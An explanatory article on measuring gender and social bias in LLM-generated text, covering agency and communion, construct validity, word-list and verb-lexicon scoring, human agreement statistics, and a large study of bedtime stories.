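# Measuring social bias in LLM-generated text: agency, stereotyped roles and LLM judges

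## What social bias in generated text is, and what agency means

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. People use them to draft biographies, reference letters, reviews and stories. Social bias in such text is a systematic difference in how a model portrays or treats people of different social groups, judged against a stated standard of fair treatment. Some bias is easy to spot, such as a slur or an openly stated stereotype. It is harder to notice when a model praises everyone but portrays members of one group as leaders and members of another as helpers.

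Two invented biographies show the less visible kind:

> Daniel Moore joined the hospital's planning office in 2015. He took charge of a team of twelve, rebuilt the admissions process and earned the admiration of his colleagues.

> Laura Moore joined the hospital's planning office in 2015. She was a valued part of a team of twelve, helped to rebuild the admissions process and earned the admiration of her colleagues.

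Daniel runs things while Laura assists, though neither text contains an insult or a negative word and both people end up admired. A program that sorts texts into positive and negative would label both positive, as one did with a similar pair in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024), which introduced the LABE benchmark for this kind of bias.

### Why one text rarely proves bias

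If a model wrote these two biographies, they would be reason to suspect bias but not enough to establish it, because the same model might describe the next Laura as the head of the department. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) frames such questions as measuring the amount of some concept in instances from a population. Here the population is everything the model would write about men and women in a given setting, and two texts are a tiny sample of it.

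In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing done with LLM help, an LLM given a neutral prompt wrote 400 essays about men and 400 about women. On average, 61.0% of the sentences in the men's essays were agentic, meaning they presented the person as acting on goals, compared with 59.1% in the women's. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual essays vary, was about 16 percentage points in both groups. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two random essays about men would differ by about 18 points on average, nearly ten times the gap between the men's and women's averages. A random essay about a man would score higher than a random essay about a woman only 53% of the time.

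Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, define bias in language style as a significant difference between two sets of documents. They divide the difference between the group averages by its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary from sample to sample. For the 800 neutral essays, the result is about 1.6, below the threshold of roughly 2 that researchers usually require for significance, so these essays don't settle whether there is a real difference. A researcher would need roughly 1,200 essays per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap that small.

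Large effects, however, usually show up even when comparing just two essays. Switching to a biased prompt lowered the agentic share in the women's essays by 1.74 standard deviations but barely changed the men's. With a shift that large, a women's essay written with the biased prompt would have a lower agentic share than one written without it about nine times in ten.

Statistics can establish that a difference exists, but calling it a bias takes a standard. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, describe "bias" as a subjective and normative term, and tie it to disparities that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. One standard in their survey is group fairness. Choose an outcome measure M, compute it for groups G and G′, and require that

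|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the evaluator will tolerate. With M as the share of agentic sentences, the neutral essays have a gap of 0.019, which passes if ε is 0.05 and fails if ε is 0.01. A competing standard asks that words appear alongside each group as often as they do in some reference collection. A model that exactly reproduced the habits of human biographers would meet that one, and would fail group fairness if the human biographies were lopsided. Two people can therefore accept every number in a study and still disagree about whether it found bias.

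### Matched prompts and repeated sampling

Researchers test whether the group made the difference by using matched prompts, which are identical except for the group they name or imply. Wan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write reference letters for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student at a Californian university, and Joseph, a 22-year-old male student there. Although the prompts didn't give Joseph a better record, the letters described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of her community and Joseph as a "natural leader".

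An LLM normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces different text on every run. Repeated sampling means running each prompt many times and comparing averages. Good designs also vary the occupation and the names so that the result doesn't depend on one scenario.

Almost any edit to a prompt changes the output a little. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers should first measure how much the output shifts when the prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning, then check whether changing the group shifts it more. If swapping "write a biography of" for "compose a biography of" shifts the agentic share by two points, a two-point difference between Daniel and Laura is not evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

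The prompt can convey the group in several ways, and the choice can affect the results. Naming the group ("a female engineer") is unambiguous, but it may alert a model trained to be careful around such words. This is one reason many researchers imply the group instead, usually with a first name. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) warns that findings depend on which names the researcher picks, and replaces names with characteristics, such as wrinkles to suggest old age. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as signals of the same groups, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions.

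Explicit cues can bring out more bias than indirect ones, even though indirect cues might seem more likely to slip past a model's training. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 favored Black and Hispanic candidates for several medical specialties when the résumé stated their race, and showed much less racial bias when only a surname hinted at it. A surname is a weak signal of race, which may explain the difference.

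The researcher can also leave the group unspecified, for example by asking for a story about a doctor and a patient, and see which groups the model puts in each role. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) takes this approach, inferring identity from the names and pronouns the model uses. Open prompts like these show whether the model includes women at all and in which roles, while matched prompts show how it describes a woman when told to write about one.

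### Agency and communion

The terms for the difference between Daniel and Laura come from psychology. David Bakan coined "agency" and "communion" as a pair, and Andrea Abele and Bogdan Wojciszke later based their dual perspective model of social judgment on them. *Navigating the Social World*, by Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, describes agency as the qualities that matter for reaching goals, or "getting ahead", and communion as those that matter for relationships, or "getting along".

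Agency is acting on goals, which includes deciding, leading, initiating and achieving. Communion is relating to others by caring, helping and keeping relationships going. Text uses agentic language when it presents a person mainly through agency, and communal language when it presents them mainly through communion.

Both qualities are desirable, so text that praises someone can still be biased along these lines. They are also separate scales, since one sentence can describe a person leading a team and looking after its newest member. People often stereotype a group as having one quality but lacking the other. According to the same psychologists, people in many countries see the elderly as warm but incompetent and the rich as competent but cold.

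The traditional gender stereotype associates men with agency and women with communion. LLMs reproduce it even when a text is written for a man or woman rather than about one. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that messages aimed at women scored higher on communal and emotional language across models, and messages aimed at men scored higher on directness and agency.

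### What agency is not

Psychologists usually count competence as part of agency. In *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016) split agency into assertiveness ("ambitious") and competence ("capable"), and questionnaires from 1,808 people in six countries supported the split. They point out that describing someone as capable gives little information about whether that person is motivated to do anything. Studies of generated text mostly use agency to mean assertiveness, but they sometimes include words for competence. Wan and colleagues, for example, give "exceptional" as an agentic adjective, though an exceptional analyst may never have decided anything. A measure that counts such words as agentic will partly measure praise for ability.

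**Power** is one participant's standing over another in an event, whereas agency is how actively one person behaves. In *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) had people label verbs for power and agency separately. In their example "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the man has less power than the tribunal; if the verb is "demanded" instead, he has authority over it. A person can also have high agency but less power than the other participant, like the woman in "She amuses him", an example from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov, 2019).

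A text can express positive sentiment toward people while giving them little agency. Field and colleagues analyzed 27,602 online articles that mentioned the #MeToo movement. The articles were sympathetic to the women who reported harassment, but often gave them little power or agency, and consistently presented men as the most powerful. Generated fiction is prone to the same mismatch because it is so consistently positive. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) notes that when an LLM writes about two characters, they mostly cooperate and support each other, and that this positivity can obscure subtler associations with their groups.

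Being the grammatical subject of a sentence is not the same as having agency. In "The princess waited for her prince", an example Sap and colleagues use, the princess is the subject of an active verb but does nothing. The instructions for human raters in *PowerTransformer* (2020) classify "Alex answered a phone call" as low in agency because Alex did not start the conversation. A person can also have agency without being the subject, as in "The whole department followed her plan", where the woman is in charge. A program that measured agency by counting how often a person is the subject would get all three sentences wrong.

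### Construct validity

Nobody can measure agency directly the way they can measure height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the same term. Construct validity is how well a score measures the concept it is named after.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of measurement. For agency, the first is the loose idea of a person who makes things happen. The second is an explicit definition, such as counting a sentence as agentic if it shows the person deciding, leading, initiating or achieving. The third is the instrument, such as a word list or instructions for human raters, and the fourth is the scores it produces. The definition can describe the idea poorly, or the instrument can fail to follow the definition, and these faults need different fixes. The paper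 argues that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the loose idea to the instrument, which makes it unclear what the scores measure.

Two of the checks they recommend, convergent and discriminant validity, come up often. A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other sound measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of something else. An agency score that rose and fell exactly with sentiment would lack discriminant validity.

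Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran both checks across 53 models and 56 benchmarks. One benchmark was BBQ, a widely used question-answering test for bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score does not distinguish the two. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy followed their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

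Desai and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Bias may have many facets, so two good tests of it could disagree, and general ability may raise scores on every test. Even so, a developer who reports only BBQ accuracy has shown rather little about bias. BBQ is not unusual in this respect, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that weaknesses in construct validity were common.

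### Comparing a score with human readers

Researchers usually test an automatic measure by checking whether it matches people's judgments of the same texts. Studies report this agreement in three ways, and the figures are not interchangeable.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the measure gives the same label as the human reference. It makes a measure look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. Field and colleagues trained a model to predict which participant a verb gives more power to, and its best version was right on 69.66% of the test verbs. A rule that always guessed the most common label was right just as often. The trained model scored far higher on F1, which reflects how well a method finds each label, including the rare ones.

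Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It does not measure whether one set is higher overall, so a program that rated every biography's agency exactly 20 points above the human rating would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings.

Chance-corrected agreement asks how much better two raters agree than they would by luck. Suppose that two readers label 100 sentences:

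| | Reader B: agentic | Reader B: communal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: agentic | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Reader A: communal | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 10 = 85 sentences, or 0.85, which looks strong. But both readers say "agentic" most of the time, so they would often agree without reading a word. By luck alone, both would say "agentic" with probability 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 and both "communal" with probability 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, which makes 0.71 in total. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

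κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reader had used the two labels equally often, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Values of 1 and 0 mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles more than two raters and missing labels.

Annotators tend to agree less about agency. For Sap and colleagues, three people labeled each verb as high, moderate or low in agency. Any two of them gave the same label 51% of the time, and alpha was 0.27. Outright contradictions were rare, since agreement rose to 94% when "moderate" was counted as compatible with high or low. Some researchers attribute low agreement more to the subject than to faulty labeling. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), which collected similar labels in three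 languages, argues that very high agreement would suggest an oversimplified task. Either way, an automatic measure of agency has to be checked against readers who partly disagree with one another.

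## Word lists: how they count agency and why they miss it

The simplest automatic measure of agency is a word count. A researcher lists words that suggest agency, such as "ambitious", and words that suggest communion, such as "kind", and a program counts how often each type appears in texts about different groups. Researchers call the list a lexicon or dictionary. They call the counting string matching because the program compares strings of letters without interpreting the sentence around them. Researchers used this method before LLMs existed and still apply it to LLM output. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), for example, applied it to more than 60,000 generated bedtime stories.

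### From a list to a score

A toy word list might have five agentic entries (`achiev*`, `ambitio*`, `confiden*`, `lead*`, `strong`) and five communal ones (`care*`, `help*`, `kind`, `support*`, `warm`). An asterisk marks a stem, which matches any word that begins with those letters, so `lead*` matches "leads", "leader" and "leadership". A program splits each text into tokens, which are roughly words, and adds one to the agentic or communal count for each token that matches an entry. "Laura is a confident leader who supports her team" has two agentic matches and one communal match.

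Longer texts contain more of every kind of word, so the program divides by length. If the texts about one group contain C matches in a category and L tokens in total, the rate per 1,000 tokens is

ρ = 1000 × C / L

The researcher then compares ρ between groups, as a difference or as a ratio.

Stems save listing every form of a word, but they also match unrelated words. The stem `care*` matches "career", which few people would call communal. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (Borchers, Gala and colleagues, 2022) used a list of masculine-coded words that includes the stem `compet*`, to catch words like "competitive" and "competition". The stem also matches "competent", which praises ability and has little to do with assertiveness.

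### The main lists

Psychologists often call agency and communion "the Big Two". Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019), in *The big two dictionaries*, wrote a dictionary for each. They followed the method behind Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the most widely used set of dictionaries in psychology. According to *The Big Two*, a set of lecture slides about their paper, a committee of six to eight trained judges proposed words, examined the lists' statistical properties and decided which words to keep. The final dictionaries have 192 entries for agency and 184 for communion.

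Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues tested the dictionaries against existing ratings of 42 professions, which 116 American adults had judged for competence and warmth. They measured how close each profession's name was in meaning to each dictionary, and the results corresponded fairly well with the ratings. This is good evidence that the dictionaries' words are close in meaning to the right concepts, but it leaves open whether counting those words in a biography gives the right answer about the person described. In a further study, they counted words in job advertisements and found more agentic than communal words for male-dominated jobs and the reverse for female-dominated ones.

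The Big Two dictionaries contain only words for the high end of each quality, so calling someone "passive" does not affect their agency score. They also don't separate assertiveness from competence. *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas and Bai, 2021) addressed both problems. It started with 341 seed words from the psychology literature and expanded them with WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and antonyms. The resulting 28 dictionaries contain 14,449 words, including 999 for ability and 774 for assertiveness. Most words in these two dictionaries are marked as high or low in that quality. The mark doesn't depend on whether the word is positive or negative, so "aggressive" is a negative word but counts as high in assertiveness.

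The expansion greatly increased coverage, the share of people's descriptions that the dictionaries can classify. When Nicolas and Bai asked 201 people to describe social groups such as "elderly" and "wealthy" in single words, the seed words covered 20.2% of the answers and the finished dictionaries covered 77%, or 84% in a second sample. But single-word answers suit a dictionary unusually well. People describe a group with adjectives such as "stubborn" when asked what it is like, whereas a story can show a stubborn person without using the word. The dictionaries have been validated only on explicit descriptions of people, and Nicolas and Bai call for more testing before researchers use them for indirect portrayals.

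A third set of words comes from *To Prefer or to Choose?* (Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2022), which uses the verbs that Sap and colleagues labeled for agency and power. Of these verbs, 2,146 have an agency label of positive, equal or negative. Negative agency is not the same as communion. In "X accepts their future", one of the paper's examples, the person has little agency but isn't caring for anyone. Stahl and colleagues also argue that an agency lexicon is not enough for rewriting biased sentences, because a verb's agency depends on its context.

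### Five ways a word count goes wrong

The toy list gives a misleading result for each of these invented sentences, and a longer list would be prone to the same kinds of mistake.

| Invented sentence | Matches on the toy list | What a reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| When the ward flooded, Priya had forty patients out before anyone upstairs answered the phone. | None | Priya took charge |
| Marta waited beside the lead pipes in a strong wind. | 2 agentic | Marta did nothing |
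| Nobody would have called Laura ambitious. | 1 agentic | Laura lacked ambition |
| Laura carried coffee to the confident, ambitious director. | 2 agentic | The director has the agency, and Laura serves |
| Ana kept watch at the window while Ben climbed the mountain and brought the lantern home. | None | Ben is the hero |

Priya's sentence contains no listed word. The toy list also misses "took charge" in the two hospital biographies of Daniel and Laura Moore, where its only match is "helped". Adding words helps only up to a point. According to *The Big Two*, the psychologists also tried dictionaries of words close in meaning to agency and communion, but these captured the two qualities less well, so the words for discussing agency are apparently a poor guide to the words people use when exercising it.

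In Marta's case, the program counts words in **the wrong sense**. Nicolas and Bai chose a sense for every seed word, so that "warm" meant a warm personality. But a program that searches a story for "warm" will also count warm soup. Software that identifies parts of speech can remove some of these errors, for example by separating the noun "lead" from the verb. According to the slides, such refinements usually don't change a study's main results, which is plausible when the errors are equally common in texts about both groups.

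**Negation** is partly fixable. Muthukumarana and colleagues discard a match if the sentence's grammar marks it as negated or if a negative word appears within three tokens of it. The three-token window would miss "Nobody would have called Laura ambitious", where "nobody" comes five tokens before "ambitious". Discarding a match also gives "She is not assertive" the same score as a sentence that doesn't mention assertiveness, although a reader learns that she lacks it.

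The agentic words in the coffee sentence describe another character. To assign them correctly, a program must work out which person each word describes, including when the text uses a pronoun. Many word-count methods omit this step and score the whole text, so agentic words about a woman's boss raise the agency score of her biography.

The last sentence conveys a role through plot alone. Swapping the names Ana and Ben makes the hero a girl but leaves every word count the same. Adding words to the list, even "climbed", can't fix this because a count doesn't record who did what.

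### The 46.65% accuracy figure

Wan and Chang report that string matching classifies sentences as agentic or communal with only 46.65% accuracy, and they cite this as a reason to train a classifier instead. They measured this on the test set of their Language Agency Classification (LAC) dataset, for which ChatGPT paraphrased biography sentences to sound agentic or communal and people checked the results. Random guessing between the two labels would average 50%, so the word list appears to do worse than chance.

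The test set has 373 sentences, of which 199 are agentic and 174 communal. A program that labeled every sentence communal would get exactly the communal ones right:

174 / 373 = 46.65%

The other reported scores match this too. F1 combines precision, the share of sentences given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of sentences deserving the label that receive it. For the communal label, precision would be 174/373 and recall 1, and the F1 would be

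2 × 174 / (373 + 174) = 0.636

The F1 score for the agentic label would be 0. The plain average of the two labels' scores, called macro F1, would be 0.3181, and the average weighted by each label's number of sentences would be 0.2968. Wan and Chang report 31.81 and 29.68 on a scale of 100.

With two labels, no other set of answers produces these three figures. The macro and weighted F1 are possible together only if the agentic F1 is zero, which means the program got no agentic sentence right. To reach the reported accuracy, it must then have got all 174 communal sentences right. The communal F1 would be higher than 0.636 unless the program also labeled all 199 agentic sentences communal.

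The baseline therefore never distinguished agentic sentences from communal ones. The paper does not report why. The program may have defaulted to "communal" when it found no listed words. The lists may also have been unsuitable. Wan and Chang describe them as the agentic and communal word lists released by Stahl and colleagues, but the paper by Stahl and colleagues describes verbs labeled for agency and power, and no communal list. A programming error is also possible, since a lexicon of about 2,000 verbs should match at least a few of 199 sentences about achievement.

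Whatever the cause, 46.65% doesn't measure how well a list performs when it finds words. To measure that, a researcher would report how many sentences contain at least one match and how often the label is right among those sentences. The first number could well be low. Wan and Chang show a pair of biographies that obviously differ in agency, yet string matching found no agentic or communal words in them, though the same fault may have caused that result.

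The sentiment baseline, which classified sentences by whether they were positive or negative, reached 52.28%, slightly less than the 53.35% that comes from labeling everything agentic. The trained classifier did far better than either baseline, with 91.69%. But its 45-point lead over string matching doesn't measure how much it would improve on a working word list.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

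Muthukumarana and colleagues provide much better evidence about what word lists can do. They asked 16 LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt specified one of 12 narrators, such as a mother or an uncle, one of 35 countries the family came from, and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They planned to collect five stories per prompt from each model, or 67,200 in total, and had 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs.

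They used the Big Two dictionaries for agency and communion and those of Nicolas and Bai for narrower traits. Short lists of career and family words came from an older test of word associations. For each category, they computed the log-rate ratio

G = log(ρ_son / ρ_daughter)

where ρ is the rate per 1,000 tokens. G is zero when the rates are equal, positive when the category is more common in stories for sons and negative when it is more common in stories for daughters. The percentage change is 100 × (e^G − 1).

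Models and settings differ in vocabulary, so the researchers also estimated G within matched contexts. A context is one combination of model, country and narrator, such as GPT-4.1 writing for a Kenyan grandmother. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts:

log E[C] = log L + α + θx

Here E[C] is the expected number of matches, L is the number of tokens, α is a separate baseline for each context, and x is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons. The adjusted G is 2θ. The baseline matters because the rate of agency words varies far more between models than between stories for sons and stories for daughters. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used 45.55 agency words per 1,000 tokens, while GPT-OSS 20B used 16.88.

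To see how the balance between agency and communion shifts, they subtract one log-rate ratio from the other and call the result recipient stereotype alignment (RSA):

RSA = G_agency − G_communion

A positive value means that stories for sons lean more toward agency, relative to communion, than stories for daughters do.

| Category | Daughters, per 1,000 tokens | Sons, per 1,000 tokens | Adjusted change for sons |
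|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

On the log scale, the 95% confidence interval is 0.075 to 0.089 for the agency effect and −0.076 to −0.063 for the communion effect, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The RSA is 0.151, meaning the ratio of agency words to communion words is 16.3% higher for sons. Assertiveness rose more than ability, so the pattern isn't only extra praise for boys' competence.

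The difference is too small to detect in a single bedtime story. An average story for a daughter has about 6.0 agency words and 9.2 communion words, and one for a son has about 6.5 and 8.6. But the difference is consistent. Pooled over the models, agency words were more common for sons and communion words for daughters with all 12 narrators and all 35 countries. Fifteen of the 16 models produced enough usable stories for separate estimates, and all 15 had a positive RSA, though Mistral 7B's was indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest RSA, at 0.402, which corresponds to a ratio about 49% higher for sons.

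The narrator's gender made little difference to agency and communion. It mattered more for sociability, where words such as "friendly" were 11% rarer for sons when a woman told the story and 18% rarer when a man did.

The career result, though dramatic, rests on only 320 matches in nearly 12 million tokens. The career list has eight entries, and three models never used any of them. RSA can also hide how a difference arises. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B have similar RSA values for different reasons. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters but fewer communion words, whereas Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and the same number of communion words.

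The program also counts words about all the characters together, and a story for a daughter need not be about a girl. Words for low morality were 19.0% more common in stories for sons, which may mean that those stories have more villains. If so, some of the additional assertive words may describe the villains, since "aggressive" counts as assertive.

How an error affects the comparison depends on whether it is related to the child's gender. Suppose that a third of the agency matches in the daughters' stories are irrelevant, like the strong wind, and that the sons' stories contain just as many. Removing them from both sides would raise the difference from 8.5% to about 13%, so errors unrelated to gender hide part of a real gap. Villains who appear mostly in the sons' stories would instead create a gap in the counts even if the boys and girls in the stories behaved alike.

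Muthukumarana and colleagues also examined the internal activations of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to see what drives the word counts. They could predict the child's gender from these activations with at least 99.75% accuracy. But swapping activations between daughter and son prompts changed the rates of agency and communion words no more than random activation changes of the same size did. The experiments therefore did not show that the model's encoding of the child's gender, at the points tested, produces the difference in vocabulary.

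### How well the counts match human readers

For a human check, the researchers selected 50 pairs of stories, matching the two stories in each pair by model, country and narrator. Three people read each pair and rated, from −2 to +2, which story placed more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, career and family. They were told to judge the characters, actions and overall message instead of individual keywords. All three were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds and Sinhala as their native language, so they are a narrow sample of readers.

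They agreed well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.758 and 0.797 for agency, communion, ability and family, compared with 0.27 when Sap and colleagues asked people to rate the agency of single verbs. Judging which of two whole stories has more agency may be easier than rating a verb in isolation.

The researchers then compared the readers' median scores with the difference in word rates for each pair, using Spearman's correlation, which checks whether two measures put the pairs in the same order:

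| Quality | Correlation between readers and word counts |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.672 |
| Agency | 0.249 |
| Family | 0.120 |
| Ability | 0.044 |

Only the communion figure is clearly above zero. For ability, the word count barely predicted which story the readers thought showed more of it. The readers agreed about as well on ability and agency as on communion, so disagreement among them can't explain the difference.

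Random variation in the counts is part of the explanation. A story has only about six agency words, and a count that small can easily rise or fall by two or three by chance. But the communion counts are not much larger, and they followed the readers' judgments reasonably well. A more likely reason is that children's stories tend to state kindness outright but show agency through events. A narrator will call a girl kind and loving, but may describe a child leading the others out of the forest without using an adjective for the child's agency. According to the slides on the Big Two dictionaries, earlier word lists consisted mainly of adjectives, although studies had found that verbs capture agency better.

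The combined measure, RSA, did better than agency alone, with a correlation of 0.492 with the readers' agency score minus their communion score. Some of that success probably comes from the communion half, and Muthukumarana and colleagues warn that the result does not establish that both halves are equally valid. They interpret their large-scale results mainly as differences in language use, not as direct measurements of what the characters do.

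They also gave the 50 pairs to an LLM judge, GPT Astra-6, with the same criteria. The judge's agreement with the readers' median scores was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.184 to 0.359 on the four qualities with enough data. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so if the readers said +2, a judge that answers +1 is penalized less than one that answers −2. Kappa and correlation measure different things, so these figures don't show whether the judge or the word list did better. But the low agreement makes it unsafe to assume that replacing a word list with an LLM will solve the problem.

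### When a word list is good enough

Word lists still have advantages. A critic can print every match, see which words produce a difference and object to any of them. The same program also gives the same counts every time it runs on the same texts, which an LLM judge may not. Lists are cheap and easy to apply to 62,873 stories, whereas paying three people to read them all would be a major undertaking. Nicolas and Bai point out that human coding is slow, gets more expensive with every text and can vary between laboratories, while a finished dictionary applies the same standard to every text.

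Convenience can also make researchers less critical. In *Moral reckoning*, Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of dictionaries for studying moral values in text to their availability and ease of use, and re-examine whether those dictionaries measure morality at all. The same question applies to agency, and the answer depends on the claim. A word count can establish that these models use 8.5% more words from the agency dictionary in stories for sons. But the claim that the models give boys more agency is about characters and events, and it needs other evidence because the correlation between the counts and the readers' judgments is 0.249.

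A list that works on human writing may also work differently on generated text. Borchers and colleagues scored job advertisements on six word-based measures of gendered language, so that they would not depend on a single list that might miss some of it. In real advertisements, several measures of male-coded language were correlated, so they averaged these into a single bias score. They did not find the same pattern in advertisements written by GPT-3, an early LLM.

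Word lists are even riskier as a target for reducing bias. Borchers and colleagues used their score to select the least biased tenth of the real advertisements for each job, 127 in all, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The new model's advertisements scored 41.8% lower than the original model's on the same measure. The researchers call word lists "a blunt tool" and acknowledge that they used one measure both to choose the training data and to evaluate the result. A model could achieve a similar improvement just by learning to avoid the listed words, so that a biography no longer called Daniel "confident" but still put him in charge of Laura.

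## Scoring who acts on whom through verbs

Swapping Ana and Ben in the sentence about the mountain changed who the hero was but left every word count the same. A program can detect the swap if it finds the subject of "climbed" and attributes the climbing to that person. To do this, it needs a lexicon of what each verb implies about the people involved, and software that identifies those people.

### A lexicon of what verbs imply

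The lexicons in use grew out of *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015). A writer who writes "x violated y" implies that x is the antagonist and y the victim, that y had some value, that something bad happened to y and that y is unhappy about it. Rashkin and colleagues call this set of implications the verb's connotation frame. In linguistics, the agent is the one who acts and the theme is the one acted on, and programs usually approximate them by the verb's subject and object. Each frame has nine entries, such as the writer's attitude toward the agent or the event's effect on the theme, each marked positive, neutral or negative.

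Rashkin and colleagues collected labels for 1,000 verbs common in the *New York Times*. People in a pilot study struggled to judge verbs in isolation, so the researchers put each verb into five short generic sentences and had three people judge each one. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.25 across questions.

Sap and colleagues added power and agency to the nine entries. Online workers labeled about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. They saw each verb in a frame such as "X rescued Y", where the placeholders kept ideas about men and women from influencing them. The power label records whether the verb gives more authority to the agent ("dominates"), to the theme ("honors") or to neither. The agency label records whether the agent seems decisive and able to push their own story forward ("determines") or not ("experiences"). The workers agreed slightly more about power (alpha of 0.34)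 than about agency.

A verb can give one person high agency and the other more power. In "She amuses him", she has high agency because she does the acting, but he has more power because he is the one who has to be pleased. The lexicon does not fully separate the two qualities, however, because Sap and colleagues include being "powerful" in their definition of high agency.

The labels are also unbalanced, with about 78% of the verbs labeled high agency and only 11% low. If high counts as +1 and low as −1, a person whose verbs were drawn at random from the lexicon would average about +0.68, so a score of +0.5 is lower than usual. For power, 73% of the verbs favor the agent and 13.5% favor the theme. A person's power score therefore depends heavily on how often they are the subject, which is a poor measure of standing. Scores are hard to interpret without comparing them between groups.

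### From a sentence to a score

Antoniak, Field and colleagues (2023), in *Riveter*, released software that carries out the whole procedure:

1. Find the people and other entities in the text.
2. Link all mentions of the same entity, so that "she" and "Priya" count as one person. This is called coreference resolution.
3. Parse the grammar of each sentence and extract the subject, verb and object.
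4. Look up the verb in the lexicon and convert its labels to +1, 0 or −1.
5. Average the scores that each entity has collected.

Field and colleagues, who used the same kind of scoring in their earlier study of #MeToo coverage, write the rules for a verb V with agent A and theme T as

Agency(A) = V_agency

Power(A) = V_power

Power(T) = −V_power

The theme gets no agency score and loses as much power as the agent gains. Field and colleagues also treat the subject of a passive verb as the theme, so Ben does not get credit for the rescue in "Ben was rescued by Ana".

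Here is an invented passage to score by hand:

> Priya rescued Daniel from the flooded ward. She amused him with stories on the way out. Then he waited by the door.

| Verb | Agent | Theme | Agency of agent | Power of agent | Power of theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rescued | Priya | Daniel | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| amused | Priya ("she") | Daniel ("him") | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| waited | Daniel ("he") | none | −1 | none | none |

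Priya's agency is (1 + 1) / 2 = +1 and Daniel's is −1, which matches what a reader would conclude. Their power scores are both (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, although few readers would call them equals. The scores are the same because the average gives amusing Daniel the same weight as saving his life.

Linking pronouns to names affects the scores even in a passage this short. If the program left "she", "him" and "he" unlinked, Daniel would have no agency score, because he is the theme in the only sentence that names him. Priya's power score would also rise to +1.

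Sap and colleagues used the same lexicon to score about 21,000 characters in 772 film scripts. They then used a logistic regression to predict each character's gender from the scores, controlling for how many words the character had. An increase of one standard deviation in the high-agency score lowered the odds that the character was a woman by about 61%, and the same increase in the low-agency score raised them by about 32%. The scores add information to counts of how many women appear. For example, *Snow White* passes the Bechdel test, which requires only that two named women talk to each other about something other than a man.

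There is less evidence on text written by LLMs. Antoniak and colleagues tried the software on 85 stories by GPT-3.5, far fewer than the 62,873 bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues needed to measure differences of a few percent. People have also applied the software to human writing, including Greek-myth fan fiction in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (2025).

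### Adding the rest of the sentence

A fixed lexicon gives a verb the same score wherever it appears. Field and colleagues contrast "The hero deserves appellation" with "The boy deserves punishment", which use the same verb but show different attitudes to the subject. They also found that the existing lexicons covered fewer than 30% of the verbs in their #MeToo articles.

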